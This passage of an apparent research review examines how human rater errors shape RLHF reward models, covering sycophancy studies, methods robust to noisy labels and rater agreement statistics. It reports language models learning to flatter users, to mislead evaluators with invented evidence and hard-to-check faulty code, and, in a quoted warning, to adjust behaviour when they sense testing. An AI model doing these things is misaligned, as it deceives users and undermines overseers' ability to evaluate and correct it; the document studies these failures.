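Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model, for example when they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The paper gives a case with four answers where the bias B is 0.32 but the agreeing answers still get the lower average score. It also proves that this can't happen when the bias is large compared with the reward model's misfit. If all choice rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 is enough to rule it out. A consistent 60% preference gives a B of 0.41, which is above this threshold. If the predictions are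 off by 4 points, the threshold rises to 0.44 and the guarantee no longer covers that preference.

Some raters may favour answers that agree with the user because they find them kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Others may hold the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. How often raters favour agreement in existing preference data is a separate empirical question.

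### Tests on public reward models

To find out how common such reward gaps are, the researchers used prompts built from quiz questions and popular misconceptions, in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

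The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

Corrections scored higher on the remaining 60–70% of prompts, where the theory predicts that optimization will make sycophancy rarer. The researchers tested both predictions with best-of-N, using answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

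The theory predicted the decreases as well as the increases, which counts in its favour. But the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the answers, so some agreement between the two was likely from the start. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, and the reward models may have reacted partly to an encouraging tone or to length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the possible effect of tone and did not control for length. They also didn't measure the raters' own bias on these prompts, so their experiments support the link from reward to behaviour, but their case for the link from raters to reward is mainly mathematical.

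### People who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides the most direct evidence about human raters. It covered two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

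The people whose judgment the study measured did not supply the training signal. For the reading task, the researchers ran the training once with a reward model fitted to earlier ratings of arguments about such questions, and once with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

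The researchers then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
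| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Participants approved more outputs after the model's training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The participants didn't try less hard, either. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after training.

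The trained models were better at arguing for wrong answers. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original models' evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and their arguments could switch from one answer to the other partway through. The trained models kept to one line of argument and produced convincing statistics. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. These programs could pass all three to five tests that a participant wrote, whereas the original models' faulty programs typically failed the first one.

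As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and their remaining mistakes misled people much less often. The problem therefore came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

These results also weaken the reassurance that Ouyang and colleagues drew from their second group of raters, because a policy can win the approval of people who had no part in its training without becoming more accurate.

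However, the study does not trace any particular human error from a label into the policy. The people who gave the earlier ratings of arguments had no time limit, so some of the exploited flaws may have arisen when the reward model was fitted to finite data. Participants also had only three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or close to 4,000 words. Few people can read that fast, so participants had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

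### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

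OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. These users were judging answers to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest.

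OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the raters Ziegler and colleagues warned about, users who enjoyed the sycophancy were poorly placed to report it as a fault.

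The episode is stronger evidence that the problem went unnoticed than of what caused it. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Its account also implies that the earlier mix of rewards had kept the users' bias under control by giving other signals more weight.

### How much the KL penalty and pretraining help

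Defenders of current methods reply that examples such as the robot hand exaggerate the danger. The robot started from random movements, so nothing kept it close to sensible behaviour. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text before any rater sees its outputs, and the KL penalty reduces its reward as it moves away from what it learned. Threatening or bribing a rater would be a very unusual output, so the penalty would be large. Experiments on overoptimization partly support this reply, since quality usually improves at first and falls only when the policy has moved further away.

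The formula for the optimal policy can be used to compare how much training must change the policy to produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Raising flattery from 30% to 76% takes 0.46 nats of KL divergence, less than the upper bound of 0.64 nats for best-of-4. At a pressure of 5, this change raises the policy's average score by 0.19, while the penalty is only 0.09. By contrast, raising an output from one in a million under the base policy to half of all outputs takes 6.2 nats. At the same pressure, this would happen only if raters preferred that output to the alternatives 94% of the time.

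The penalty therefore protects well against outlandish behaviour but poorly against faults that the base policy already shows fairly often. People who think training magnifies rater errors add that a fluent argument with an invented statistic is more likely to win raters over than a threat or a bribe, since raters know a chatbot can't follow through on either. Pretraining also supplies plenty of examples of persuasive writing.

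A stronger penalty reduces both the harm from rater errors and the benefit from correct ratings, because it limits how far the policy moves in either direction. At a pressure of 1, a wrong 60% majority raises flattery from 30% to only 39%. A correct majority of the same size lowers it from 30% to only 22%, compared with 5% at a pressure of 5.

Pretraining also helps when it has given the model firm knowledge. The change in the rate of flattery is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the base policy almost never flatters. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification then effectively disappears. In the running example, a base rate of 1% would rise to 7% at a pressure of 5, which is a small change in absolute terms but still makes flattery seven times as common. A model that is unsure between two answers has much less protection, and raters may well be unsure about the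 same questions.

These protections also depend on what the base policy can do. A more capable model can write a persuasive wrong answer more often, so the same penalty does less to prevent the exploit. Christiano has become much more worried as models have improved. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). His warning covers much more than rater error, but a model that can work out what its evaluator wants can more easily exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In an interview that month, he said that better graders and fixes for exploited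 rewards would help for the next few generations of models (summarized in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He did not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

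## The view that better training methods can repair the errors

The first two views accept the usual training loss, but a third group of researchers changes it. They treat rater errors as a technical fault and argue that developers can correct for it if they know how raters go wrong. Some average several reward models or adjust for the measured error rates of automatic graders, but most of this work deals with the raters' labels.

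### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The simplest remedy is for random flips at a known rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss on each comparison with

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the flip rate, L(recorded) is the ordinary loss on the comparison as recorded, and L(reversed) is the loss with winner and loser swapped. At a flip rate of 20%, training multiplies L(recorded) by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and L(reversed) by −0.2/0.6 = −0.33, then adds the results.

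The correction works because the effects of wrong labels cancel on average. Suppose A should win a comparison. Four times in five the label favours A, and the corrected loss is 1.33 × L(A wins) − 0.33 × L(B wins). One time in five the label favours B, and the two weights are swapped. On average, L(A wins) gets a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and L(B wins) gets −0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0. The average is therefore the loss that error-free labels would have given. The same holds at any flip rate below 50%, as long as e is the true rate.

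In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels turned a 90% preference for A into a recorded share of 74%. Ordinary training learns the 74%, and the corrected loss recovers the 90%. An older remedy, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. This keeps the policy from fitting any single label too closely, but here it would learn a preference of only 64%.

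The correction makes training noisier. If the scores of two outputs differ by h, random flips give the corrected loss a variance of

e(1 − e)h² / (1 − 2e)²

This is 0.44h² at a flip rate of 20%, 6h² at 40% and about 25h² at 45%. At 45% the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so training subtracts one large number from another, and a chance surplus of wrong labels can greatly distort the result. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the formula divides by zero.

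A wrong guess about the flip rate also does harm. The corrected loss fits a preference of (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where q is the recorded share and e is the assumed flip rate. If a developer assumes 20% flips when there are none, a recorded share of 90% becomes 117%. A preference can't exceed 100%, so training widens the score gap without limit. The same thing happens when a large network memorizes a comparison that occurs only once, because the recorded share for that comparison is 100%. The paper's proofs avoid the problem by limiting the size of the policy's parameters.

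For simple policies with d adjustable parameters and n comparisons, the researchers prove that the trained policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at most an amount of order

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

Robust DPO corrects the bias that flipped labels cause, but it can't restore the information they destroyed, so it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. Flips increase the number of comparisons that reward models need by the same factor. Robust DPO also requires the base policy's outputs to cover the features that matter.

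In Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had been flipped at random. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 on this measure, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Applying the correction to a separate reward model raised the policy's average from 0.78 to 0.94. The researchers chose the flip rate themselves. When it is unknown, they propose using cross-validation to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons.

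### Treating errors as outliers

A single flip rate is a poor description if most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own error term instead. Their method, R3M, changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(recorded winner preferred) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

A positive δ explains a surprising label without any change to the scores. If δ were free, training could explain every label this way and learn nothing, so the method adds a penalty of λ × δ to the loss. For given scores, the best value is

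δ = log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), or zero if that is negative

If λ is 0.6, δ stays at zero unless the reward model scores the recorded loser at least 0.41 above the winner. Past that point, δ grows just enough to hold the label's pull on the scores at 0.6. Under the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts a score gap of 3 has a pull of 0.95. R3M therefore keeps suspicious labels but limits their influence, and it adds negligible computation.

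Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned scores shrinks to zero if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, the condition holds if 10,000 comparisons contain 100 bad labels and a million contain 1,000. It fails if raters make mistakes at a steady rate, such as 5%, as one would expect them to. The proof also sets the penalty at the equivalent of λ = 1, where every error term δ is zero. The guarantee therefore holds for ordinary training too, so evidence that the error terms help has to come from experiments.

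Those experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of simulated error, each at three levels: more mistakes on close pairs, too much weight on the end of a clip, and reversed labels on the clearest pairs. R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings, but some of the wins were of little practical use. For example, with about a quarter of the labels reversed on the clearest pairs, the simulated cheetah earned 21% of what it could earn with the true reward when trained with R3M, compared with 9% under the ordinary loss.

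The researchers also applied R3M to two sets of real human comparisons without adding any errors. They trained Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had another model compare its outputs with those of the version before preference training. R3M raised the win rate over that version from 60% to 64% for dialogue and from 58% to 62% for summaries. Each test used 800 prompts, so chance could account for much of a four-point gain.

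R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. These figures depend on λ and on what the model has learned, so they should not be read as error rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleanlab, a tool that searches for mislabelled data, flagged 39% of the same dialogue collection.

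### Filtering and relabelling

A developer can also discard or reverse suspicious labels instead of limiting their influence. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does both. The method relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

RIME derives its cut-off from the labels it has already accepted as correct. If the loss on those labels is at most 0.1, the reward model gives each correct choice a probability of at least 90.5%. A wrong label on a similar pair would therefore have a probability of at most 9.5% and a loss of at least 2.35. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the cut-off, which is set higher at the start because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and correct labels on unfamiliar clips can also have a high loss. If the loss is above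 6.9, which means the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label before training on it. It does not train on labels whose loss falls between the two limits.

The weakness of this procedure is that it uses the reward model's own predictions to select the labels that train it. If those predictions are wrong at the start, the procedure discards correct labels that contradict them and keeps wrong labels that agree, which makes the model more confident in the same mistake in the next round. The robot also learns whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, so new comparisons come from the wrong kind of behaviour.

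Cheng and colleagues reduce the risk with a warm start. Before any labels arrive, the robot explores by seeking unfamiliar situations, and the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each one is. This training has little to do with the task, but it gives the reward model a better start than random weights. On a simulated walking task with 30% of labels flipped at random, the full RIME method scored 741. Without the warm start it scored 457, hardly better than the 431 scored by PEBBLE, the algorithm RIME builds on, which has no protection against label errors.

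On a task where a robot arm presses a button, also with 30% of the labels flipped, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22% when each had 20,000 labels. With only 10,000, RIME's success rate fell to 39%, so filtering did not remove the need for more data.

The paper also includes a small test with five students who had no background in robotics. They compared clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips, and almost 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels, and did much better than PEBBLE. Some of the disagreement may have been about what makes a good backflip, but this test is better evidence than one with randomly flipped labels.

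### Errors that vary from one output to the next

Raters make more mistakes on some outputs than on others, so later methods estimate a separate error rate for each. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this for DPO. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the flip formula from the averaging view, but lets e vary:

loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

Here p is the policy's own estimate of the probability that the recorded winner is better. A small additional model predicts e from the lengths of the two outputs, how improbable their wording is under the policy, and how far apart their implied scores are. If the predicted e is 50%, the comparison has no effect on the policy. If it is above 50%, training pushes the policy towards the output that the rater rejected. Training alternates between the two models, after a warm-up for the one that predicts errors.

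Xu and colleagues prove that this loss leads to the same policy as clean labels would if the estimated error rates are accurate, and that those estimates converge quickly to the true rates if the policy is accurate. Because each proof requires either the estimates or the policy to be accurate already, the two together don't show that training will find both from a poor start.

In tests on Pythia, a one-billion-parameter model, the researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels in a pattern that depended on features of the outputs. At 40%, FA-DPO picked the better output in 71% of clean test comparisons, against 52% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO was right in 48%, slightly worse than guessing, because it assumes a single flip rate, which didn't fit these errors. With Llama-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, FA-DPO reached 79% and ordinary DPO 65%.

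However, the simulated errors suited the method, because the researchers generated them with a model of the same form as FA-DPO's error predictor. They reversed a label whenever that model gave a chance of error above 80%. They made the task harder for FA-DPO by giving it only the lengths, but the errors remained highly predictable. FA-DPO also can't represent a rater who favours longer answers. Its features are the same whichever output is better, so it can learn that raters err more often when lengths differ, but not that they err towards the longer output. The same problem arises when raters favour answers that agree with the user or sound confident.

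SelectiveRM, the method in the optimal-transport paper, looks for labels that don't fit with those of similar outputs, rather than trying to model errors. Optimal transport matches two collections of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here, one collection holds outputs with human ratings, and the other holds outputs with the reward model's predicted ratings. A match is close if the two outputs have similar meanings and their ratings agree. If nine similar refusals are labeled "safe" and a tenth is labeled "unsafe", the tenth has no close match.

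Ordinary optimal transport must match everything, so the reward model would have to fit the tenth label. SelectiveRM matches only a set fraction, roughly one minus the expected error rate, and trains on the matched part. Pan and colleagues tested it on three public datasets with injected errors. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the clean labels and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On HelpSteer, a collection of helpfulness ratings, R² rose from 0.09 with ordinary training to 0.31. The policies improved less. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a policy trained with the new reward model scored 0.745 for safety, compared with 0.727.

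Many of the same researchers went on to publish *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal the error rate of each output. CleanRM therefore adds a small set of trusted labels, equal to 5% of the training data in the main experiments. It first trains a network to estimate two rates for each output, the chance that raters mark it down when it is good (μ) and the chance that they approve it when it is bad (ν). It then converts each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into

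corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 10% and ν is 30%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. The corrected labels then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for an output that is actually good, and 0 for a bad one. CleanRM again uses optimal transport, adjusting the estimated rates until the corrected labels match the trusted ones on similar outputs. It then trains the reward model with a version of robust DPO's corrected loss that uses these two rates.

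The table gives R² for each method under the same injected errors.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate rates with a single rate for all outputs, the HelpSteer figure fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The downstream gains were larger than in the earlier paper. One policy's HarmBench safety score was 0.67 with ordinary training, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with Pan and colleagues' method. Both methods work on ratings of single outputs, and the researchers leave comparisons between outputs to future work.

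### Errors that the designers did not choose

Except with the five students and the unaltered datasets in the R3M paper, the researchers tested these methods on errors they had injected themselves. For Robust DPO and RIME, these were mostly random flips, and for the later methods they were patterns that a program generated from known features. Such experiments can show that a method repairs the errors it was built for, but real raters may make different errors.

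In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME outside its original conditions. On three simulated robots, they placed errors on clips that looked alike, on clips with very different forces at the joints, or on pairs that the reward model scored nearly equally. They also combined these rules. At an error rate of 10%, the patterned errors they propose were harder for RIME than random ones in 83% of cases.

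The type of error sometimes made a large difference. With 30% errors on the running task, RIME scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model scored most nearly equal. RIME detects errors by looking for labels that differ sharply from the reward model's predictions, and when the model scores a pair about equally, neither label differs much from its prediction. But on the walking task, RIME scored 363 with random errors and 625 when the errors were correlated with differences in joint force, perhaps because the pattern made them easier to detect.

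Patterned errors can also be inherently less harmful than random ones. In one experiment, a small vision-language model replaced the rater in a pole-balancing task and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. The agent still learned reasonably well, while random errors at the same rate ruined training. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm.

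Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three algorithms that don't try to remove errors, including PEBBLE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the walking task and 56% with a four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than that only on the running task. Results also varied widely between the five runs of each setting. RIME's advantage under random flips clearly doesn't carry over to every kind of error, but the study doesn't show that filtering generally makes results worse. Its errors were also simulated, and human raters can't see which pairs a reward model is unsure about.

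### What the labels cannot reveal

Better algorithms may well cope with more of these patterns. There is one limit, however, that no choice of loss function can remove. Suppose that on medical questions raters choose a confident answer over a hesitant one 60% of the time. Under the flip formula, each of these explanations fits the data perfectly:

| True preference for the confident answer | Flip rate |
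|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 30% | 75% |

The confident answer is better in the first two cases and worse in the third. More comparisons would measure the 60% more precisely but would not help distinguish between the explanations. Replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e leaves the recorded share unchanged.

Each method relies on an assumption to separate wrong labels from correct ones. Robust DPO assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong, and R3M assumes that wrong labels are rare. RIME relies on whatever the reward model learns first, and SelectiveRM relies on the agreement among similar outputs. These assumptions are sensible when mistakes are scattered. When most raters share a mistake, all four assumptions favor the wrong labels, because the mistake is then the common and consistent pattern and the correct labels are the outliers. RIME might even reverse the correct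 labels. The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that its approach may fail when errors follow the same patterns as clean data.

Trusted labels can settle the question if they really are more reliable. The CleanRM paper suggests getting them from expert audits or repeated labelling. Repeated labelling won't help if the new raters share the old ones' misconception. The extra information has to come from a reference answer, a working test or a person who can see more than the original raters could. In the robot hand example, the white lines let raters see more.

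The amount of trusted data needed can be small. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM's gains levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. In the medical example, a hundred trusted comparisons would measure the true preference to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish 30% from 60%. But the developer would first have to suspect that the raters were making errors on medical questions.

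## Are raters' errors random or patterned?

The averaging view is correct only if raters' mistakes are random, and the magnifying view only if they recur in circumstances that a reward model can learn to recognize. Researchers cannot easily tell which happens because most outputs have no agreed correct rating, so they measure how often people agree with one another and search the comparisons for features that sway raters' choices.

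### What agreement rates measure

An agreement rate is the share of questions on which two people make the same choice. It means little without its chance level, which is 50% when raters choose between two outputs and 25% when they pick the best of four.

Ziegler and colleagues had five raters answer 5% of their best-of-four questions, and two of the paper's authors then answered a sample of 100 of these for each of two tasks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement on the much more varied requests they used to train InstructGPT.

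| Task | Two raters | Rater and researcher | Two researchers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler, happiest continuation of a story | 38% | 44% | 62% | 25% |
| Ziegler, best summary | 46% | 38% | 61% | 25% |
| Stiennon, better summary | 72% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang, raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | – | – | 50% |
| Ouyang, new raters | 77.3% | – | – | 50% |

The main text of the Ziegler paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which its authors agreed with raters, but its appendix gives them as the rates at which raters agreed with each other. The full breakdown used here comes from the appendix.

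Agreement varies widely around the averages. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Each of the hardest pairs consisted of two summaries from the same policy, which are often about equally good.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that raters are accurate. The unscreened new raters in the InstructGPT study agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. The unscreened raters may have been more careful or may have relied on the same shortcuts.

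### The majority of three raters

Two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong, so each is usually right more often than they agree. Suppose both choose the better of two outputs with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each person is right about 83% of the time.

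This can be tested, because Stiennon and colleagues had several raters judge some of the same pairs. When they replaced a single rater's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers are all right 83% of the time and err independently, the majority of three is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.92

and it should agree with a researcher 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of the time. The observed 77% is very close to this, so the errors that show up as disagreement look nearly independent.

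The rise in agreement also rules out the idea that people disagreed only because, in some pairs, neither option was clearly better. If everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest, two people would again agree 72% of the time. But the majority of three random guesses is as random as a single guess, so using a majority would have left the rate at 72%.

But the calculation doesn't account for mistakes that raters and researchers share. Suppose that on one pair in ten, everyone leans towards the worse summary as strongly as they lean towards the better one on the other nine. Every agreement rate would stay the same, but each person would be right only 77% of the time, a majority of three 84%, and a majority of thousands at most 90%.

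The raters here may have shared the same mistakes, because the researchers trained them to agree with the researchers' own judgments. The researchers explained their choices during training, kept the raters who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the worst performers. This should reduce careless errors, but it also passes on any mistaken preference the researchers held.

Attempts to clean the data also supported the averaging view. Labels that raters had little confidence in were less useful than others, but removing them made the reward model worse. Removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Both results make sense if the weaker labels contained a correct signal and mostly random errors.

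### A shortcut that raters had in common

In the earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, raters judging summaries agreed with one another more often than with the authors. This is odd if everyone was looking for the same best summary and the authors were better at finding it.

A similar calculation predicts how often an author and a rater should agree if their errors are random. Suppose each person picks the best of four outputs with probability a and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two people with the same a then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)²/3. For the story continuations, the agreement rates imply that authors were right 78% of the time and raters 56%, so an author and a rater should agree on 47% of questions. The measured rate was 44%, give or take 5 points. For the summaries, the implied accuracies are 77% and 65%, which predict 53% agreement, but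 the measured rate was 38%, give or take 5 points. Raters of summaries must have been using some standard that the authors didn't share.

The trained policy's behavior suggests that raters erred by favoring copied text. Its summaries consisted of whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries, by similar margins. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked mainly for copying because it is a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate.

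How much of this was error is debatable. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences usually were accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copier accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from a version that had first learned from human summaries and copied much less. Raters followed their instructions fairly well, but the result was not what the researchers wanted.

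### The estimate that 39% of labels are wrong

Some reported error rates are much higher. In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues treat Cleanlab's figure of 39% as an estimate of how many labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a well-known collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Cleanlab flags a label when a model's predictions conflict with it strongly enough. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, but no person rechecked the labels.

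The software also flagged 48% of SHP, another collection of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% of three collections in which each output has its own rating. Part of this difference is probably an artefact of the method, which works on single outputs, so each comparison has to be split into a "good" label and a "bad" one. A good reply that lost to a better one is then labelled "bad", and if a model correctly predicts "good", the label will look like a rater's mistake.

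There is another reason to doubt that 39% of the labels are random errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a simple statistical model to predict raters' choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with 71.3% accuracy. If 39% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect judge of quality would match only 61% of them. Random flips can therefore affect at most about 29% of the labels in that part. Any further errors would have to follow a pattern that a simple model can predict.

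### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues built their model to find out what raters reward. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices with the others held fixed. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

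This is evidence of a pattern, but a reply can match the user's beliefs because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it, in three collections of human comparisons. The model's judgments matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of test items.

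Across all claims, raters had a modest preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 53% in Community Alignment, which was collected from raters in five countries.

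The table shows how the preference varied with the user's claim. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
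| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally prefer flattery. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreeing is right. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and this is the kind of error that the magnifying view is about. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies in their own conversations, whereas the HH-RLHF raters only imagined that they had written the request. The contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but the collections differ in other ways too, so comparing them is not a clean test.

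A reward model can learn to favor agreement too broadly even when raters make no mistakes. If users are usually right, a preference for responses that agree with them is justified on average, but the model may also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

### Persuasive falsehoods and longer answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception, and five raters chose between a reply that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed with it. To make the wrong replies persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The raters had no internet access and were not the users who held the beliefs.

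Raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly, and on the hardest group it preferred the false reply 45% of the time. It also strongly favoured detail, choosing the false reply 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. These errors are patterned in a way that matters for training, because they depend on how difficult the question is and how well the wrong answer is written. The researchers had selected the false replies for persuasiveness, so the rates don't measure how often raters make such mistakes in ordinary data. They also don't separate the effect of a confident tone from that of other things that make a reply convincing.

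Evidence that raters favor length comes from work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones used for comparison. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after a correction for length. Length also explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of this preference is justified, because a longer summary can include more of what matters. But a reward model trained on the same choices may reward length even when the extra words add nothing.

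### Raters who contradict themselves

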